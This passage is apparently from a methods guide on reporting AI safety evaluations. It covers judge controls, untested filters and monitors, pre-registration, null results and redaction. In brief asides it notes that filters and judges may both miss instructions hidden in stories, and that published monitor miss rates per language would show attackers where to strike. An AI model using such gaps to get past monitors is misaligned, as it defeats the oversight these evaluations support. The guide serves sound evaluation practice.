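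A missing control doesn't make the conclusion false. In a review of an Anthropic report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low, but found that the report's evidence was not enough to show it. Evaluators who believe more than their test can show should state the belief separately and explain where it comes from.

### A null result without a positive control

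Panossian's study, published in August 2026, is a good example of how to report a missing control. It tests whether the layout of a prompt affects how similarly two OpenAI models turn the same verbal theory into a computer program. One layout was ordinary prose, and the other presented the same statements as labelled instructions. The models wrote 320 programs. The first part changed one input to each program at a time and found no clear difference between the layouts.

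Panossian then looked for faults that could have produced this null result. The main measure is a ratio, so a denominator close to zero could have distorted it, but no denominator was that small. The programs might also have ignored the inputs, in which case no layout could have helped. Programs built from one of the five theories often failed the check for this (51 of 64 audits), but those built from another rarely did (5 of 64), so the fault was not general.

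The study does not rule out a third possible fault. Some of its checks match each program with its closest counterpart from the other model, and these matches were unreliable in most of the 16 blocks. Panossian also states that the study had no positive control, so there is "no measured floor" on what it could have found.

Under the classification above, this result is inconclusive. Panossian was looking for an effect of at least 0.15 on the main measure, and two versions of the analysis gave 0.03 and −0.04. Nothing shows how often the study would have detected a true effect of 0.15. A positive control could have been a set of programs altered to be more alike by a known amount under one layout.

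Even this careful paper doesn't mention the missing control in its abstract or conclusion, which are the parts most people read. Panossian explains it only in the results and discussion.

The second part of the study shows how hard it is to follow a validity rule. Panossian had registered 13 validity checks and required all of them to pass. One failed because three runs had to restart after a timeout on the local computer, so the software marked this part "INVALID". Panossian reports the results as valid, arguing that the failed check only counted attempts and had no bearing on the data.

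That is probably right about the data, since a later check of 1,280 file fingerprints found no mismatches. But the registered order was meant to prevent this kind of after-the-fact decision. Panossian discloses the conflict near the start of the paper, so readers can apply the original rule if they prefer. The hypothesis lacks support either way. Panossian recommends that future studies register a policy for repeating runs after such failures.

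### Safeguards that nobody tested

Reports often add that a filter or monitor would stop any harm the evaluation missed. Anthropic relies partly on this argument for Opus 4.6, claiming that limits on the model's abilities make ambitious harmful actions very difficult when security and monitoring safeguards are in place. A report that uses a safeguard to support its conclusion should state the safeguard's status, such as whether it was tested, just as it should for a control.

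Suppose the evaluator of the 520 prompts has an upper bound of 0.80%, and the company also uses a filter that it expects to block 90% of harmful replies. Counting the filter's expected effect would lower the bound to 0.08%. If nobody has tested the filter, the report should list its status as "not run" and keep the bound at 0.80%. The report can mention the filter, but the conclusion should not depend on it.

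If the filter has blocked 20 of 20 planted harmful replies, that is some evidence that it works, but at 95% confidence it could still miss up to 14% of similar replies. If the planted replies were blunt and real attackers disguise theirs, the filter's status is "run on unlike cases".

The filter and the judge may also have the same weakness. If both miss instructions hidden in a story, the filter will let through the same replies that the evaluation missed. The evaluator should therefore test the filter on replies that the judge gets wrong. They should also check whether the filter was already active during the test. If it was, the 0.80% already includes its effect, and crediting the filter separately would count that effect twice.

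Some safeguards are procedures that people carry out, such as suspending an account within an hour of an alert. If staff have never rehearsed the procedure, its status is also "not run".

### Rewriting "we found no evidence of the behaviour"

Suppose three evaluators each send a model the 520 prompts, and in each case the judge flags nothing. With a threshold of 1%, they should write different things, even though all three could write "we found no evidence of the behaviour".

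The first evaluator sent the same prompts to a copy of the model without refusal training, had people confirm 30 of its harmful replies, and ran them past the judge:

> The judge flagged none of the model's replies to 520 single English requests, and it caught all 30 known harmful replies to the same requests. At 95% confidence, the model gives harmful replies to fewer than 0.80% of requests of this kind.

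The second never tested the judge:

> The judge flagged none of the model's replies to 520 single-turn English requests. We have not tested whether the judge recognises harmful replies, so we cannot say that fewer than 1% of replies to such requests are harmful. To support that claim, the judge would have to catch at least 58% of harmful replies.

The third tested the judge on ten harmful replies, having decided beforehand that it had to catch at least half:

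> The judge flagged none of the model's replies to 520 single English requests, but it caught only six of ten known harmful replies. The true rate of harmful replies could be as high as 2.7%, so this test does not show whether it is below 1%.

If the judge had caught none of the ten, the third evaluator would write that the test was invalid and provided no evidence about the rate.

Summary tables usually have a column for the result but none for the controls, so all three would appear as "0 of 520" or a green tick. Adding two columns solves this.

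| Evaluation | Flagged | Known harmful replies caught | Upper bound on the rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 520 | 30 of 30 | 0.80% | Negative |
| Second | 0 of 520 | Not run | None established | Inconclusive: judge untested |
| Third | 0 of 520 | 6 of 10 | 2.7% | Inconclusive: bound above 1% |

If a control wasn't run, the evaluator should write "not run" in that control's cell in the results table. A footnote disappears when someone copies the table into a slide, and readers may take an empty cell to mean that the control didn't apply.

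An abstract may have room for only one sentence about each result. The caveat survives best in the same clause as the finding, so that nobody can quote one without the other:

- **Passed controls:** "The model gave harmful replies to fewer than 0.80% of single English requests (95% confidence)."
- **Untested control:** "An untested judge flagged none of 520 replies, which leaves the rate of harmful replies unknown."
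- **Inconclusive:** "A judge that caught six of ten known harmful replies flagged none of 520, so the rate could be as high as 2.7%."

The same care applies to a report's overall conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) complains that Anthropic concedes several objections in the body of its August 2026 report but doesn't change its conclusions. A writer can avoid this with a final check that every "failed" or "not run" status has led to a weaker claim in the summary.

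### Registering the test in advance

Evaluators can write these sentences before the test, leaving only the numbers blank, so that they have less room to soften an unwelcome result. Panossian did something similar by registering the exact sentence that each outcome would permit.

Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that pre-registration matters more when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 ways of testing whether language models are swayed by an irrelevant number, a bias called anchoring. The results ranged from a strong bias to a strong bias in the opposite direction, depending on the model, prompt and other choices. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their results as a robust finding.

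The same freedom can produce a false null. If an evaluator tries ten independent sets of 299 prompts and reports only the cleanest, the chance that a model with a 1% harm rate appears clean rises from about 5% to about 40%. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore report how many prompts and models they tried during development. They also fix the judge's instructions and the rules for handling refused or malformed answers, and report every planned variant, including the nulls.

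One objection is that researchers can run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about this, though a public record makes the lie riskier. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stronger protection, which is to register the analysis and then run it on the next suitable model to come out. Researchers can't tune the analysis to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register.

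They tried this on two tasks where the true effect was zero, including looking for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it produced none on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In their own registered trial, six of seven such configurations produced no false effect on the new model. Testing on a second model therefore catches most false effects, but not all of them.

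Developers who already prepare tests before the next model exists can adopt this with little extra work, though they would still have to rerun the positive controls on the new model. Thomas and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what rate of unusable outputs will lead researchers to abandon a model. A safety evaluation report should list an abandoned model as untested.

If a registered criterion turns out to be flawed, the evaluator should leave the original in place and add a correction beside it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) follows this rule. Its software also checks the model's identifier after every call and stops if it differs from the registered one, which prevents a silent update from changing the model being tested.

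### Which results to publish

Null results are scarce in the AI literature. *Reproducibility* (2025) attributes this to rejection by journals, the time it takes to write them up and the few citations they receive, and suggests funding conference workshops for them. Psychology offers a rough idea of how many null results can be missing from a field's literature. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, a newsletter article, cites a comparison in which 96% of conventional psychology papers supported their hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results.

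The article recommends publishing a sound result that would change a reasonable reader's mind, and labelling it inconclusive if the evidence can't distinguish between the possible explanations. If a fixable fault may explain the result, the team should fix it and rerun the test before publishing.

This advice assumes that a negative result is unwelcome, as when a model fails to beat a simpler one. In safety testing, the developer usually wants a null result, so the results most likely to go unreported are the inconclusive and invalid ones, along with any harmful behaviour that a rerun didn't reproduce. A developer should publish the number of evaluations it started next to the number it reports, and say what happened to the rest. When it reruns a test, it should also keep the first run on record. Otherwise, it could repeat the test until it found no problem.

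### What to withhold

Details such as working jailbreaks, harmful replies or the makeup of a dangerous positive control would help attackers. Evaluators can usually withhold these and still publish the counts, the status of each control, the detection rates, the exclusions and the upper bound. Readers can then judge how strong the evidence is.

The evaluator should also describe what was redacted. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed the redactions, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and further details of a checklist of assurances, and stated that none of them had affected the conclusions. Without such a description, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides dangerous instructions or a failed control.

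Figures that show how strong the evidence is can be too sensitive to publish. For example, reporting that a monitor misses 40% of attacks in a particular language would tell attackers which language to use. An independent reviewer can vouch for the withheld figures instead, as STREAM allows. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its sabotage report for this kind of review. Until a reviewer has confirmed a withheld detection rate, the public summary should present the claim as if the control had not been run.
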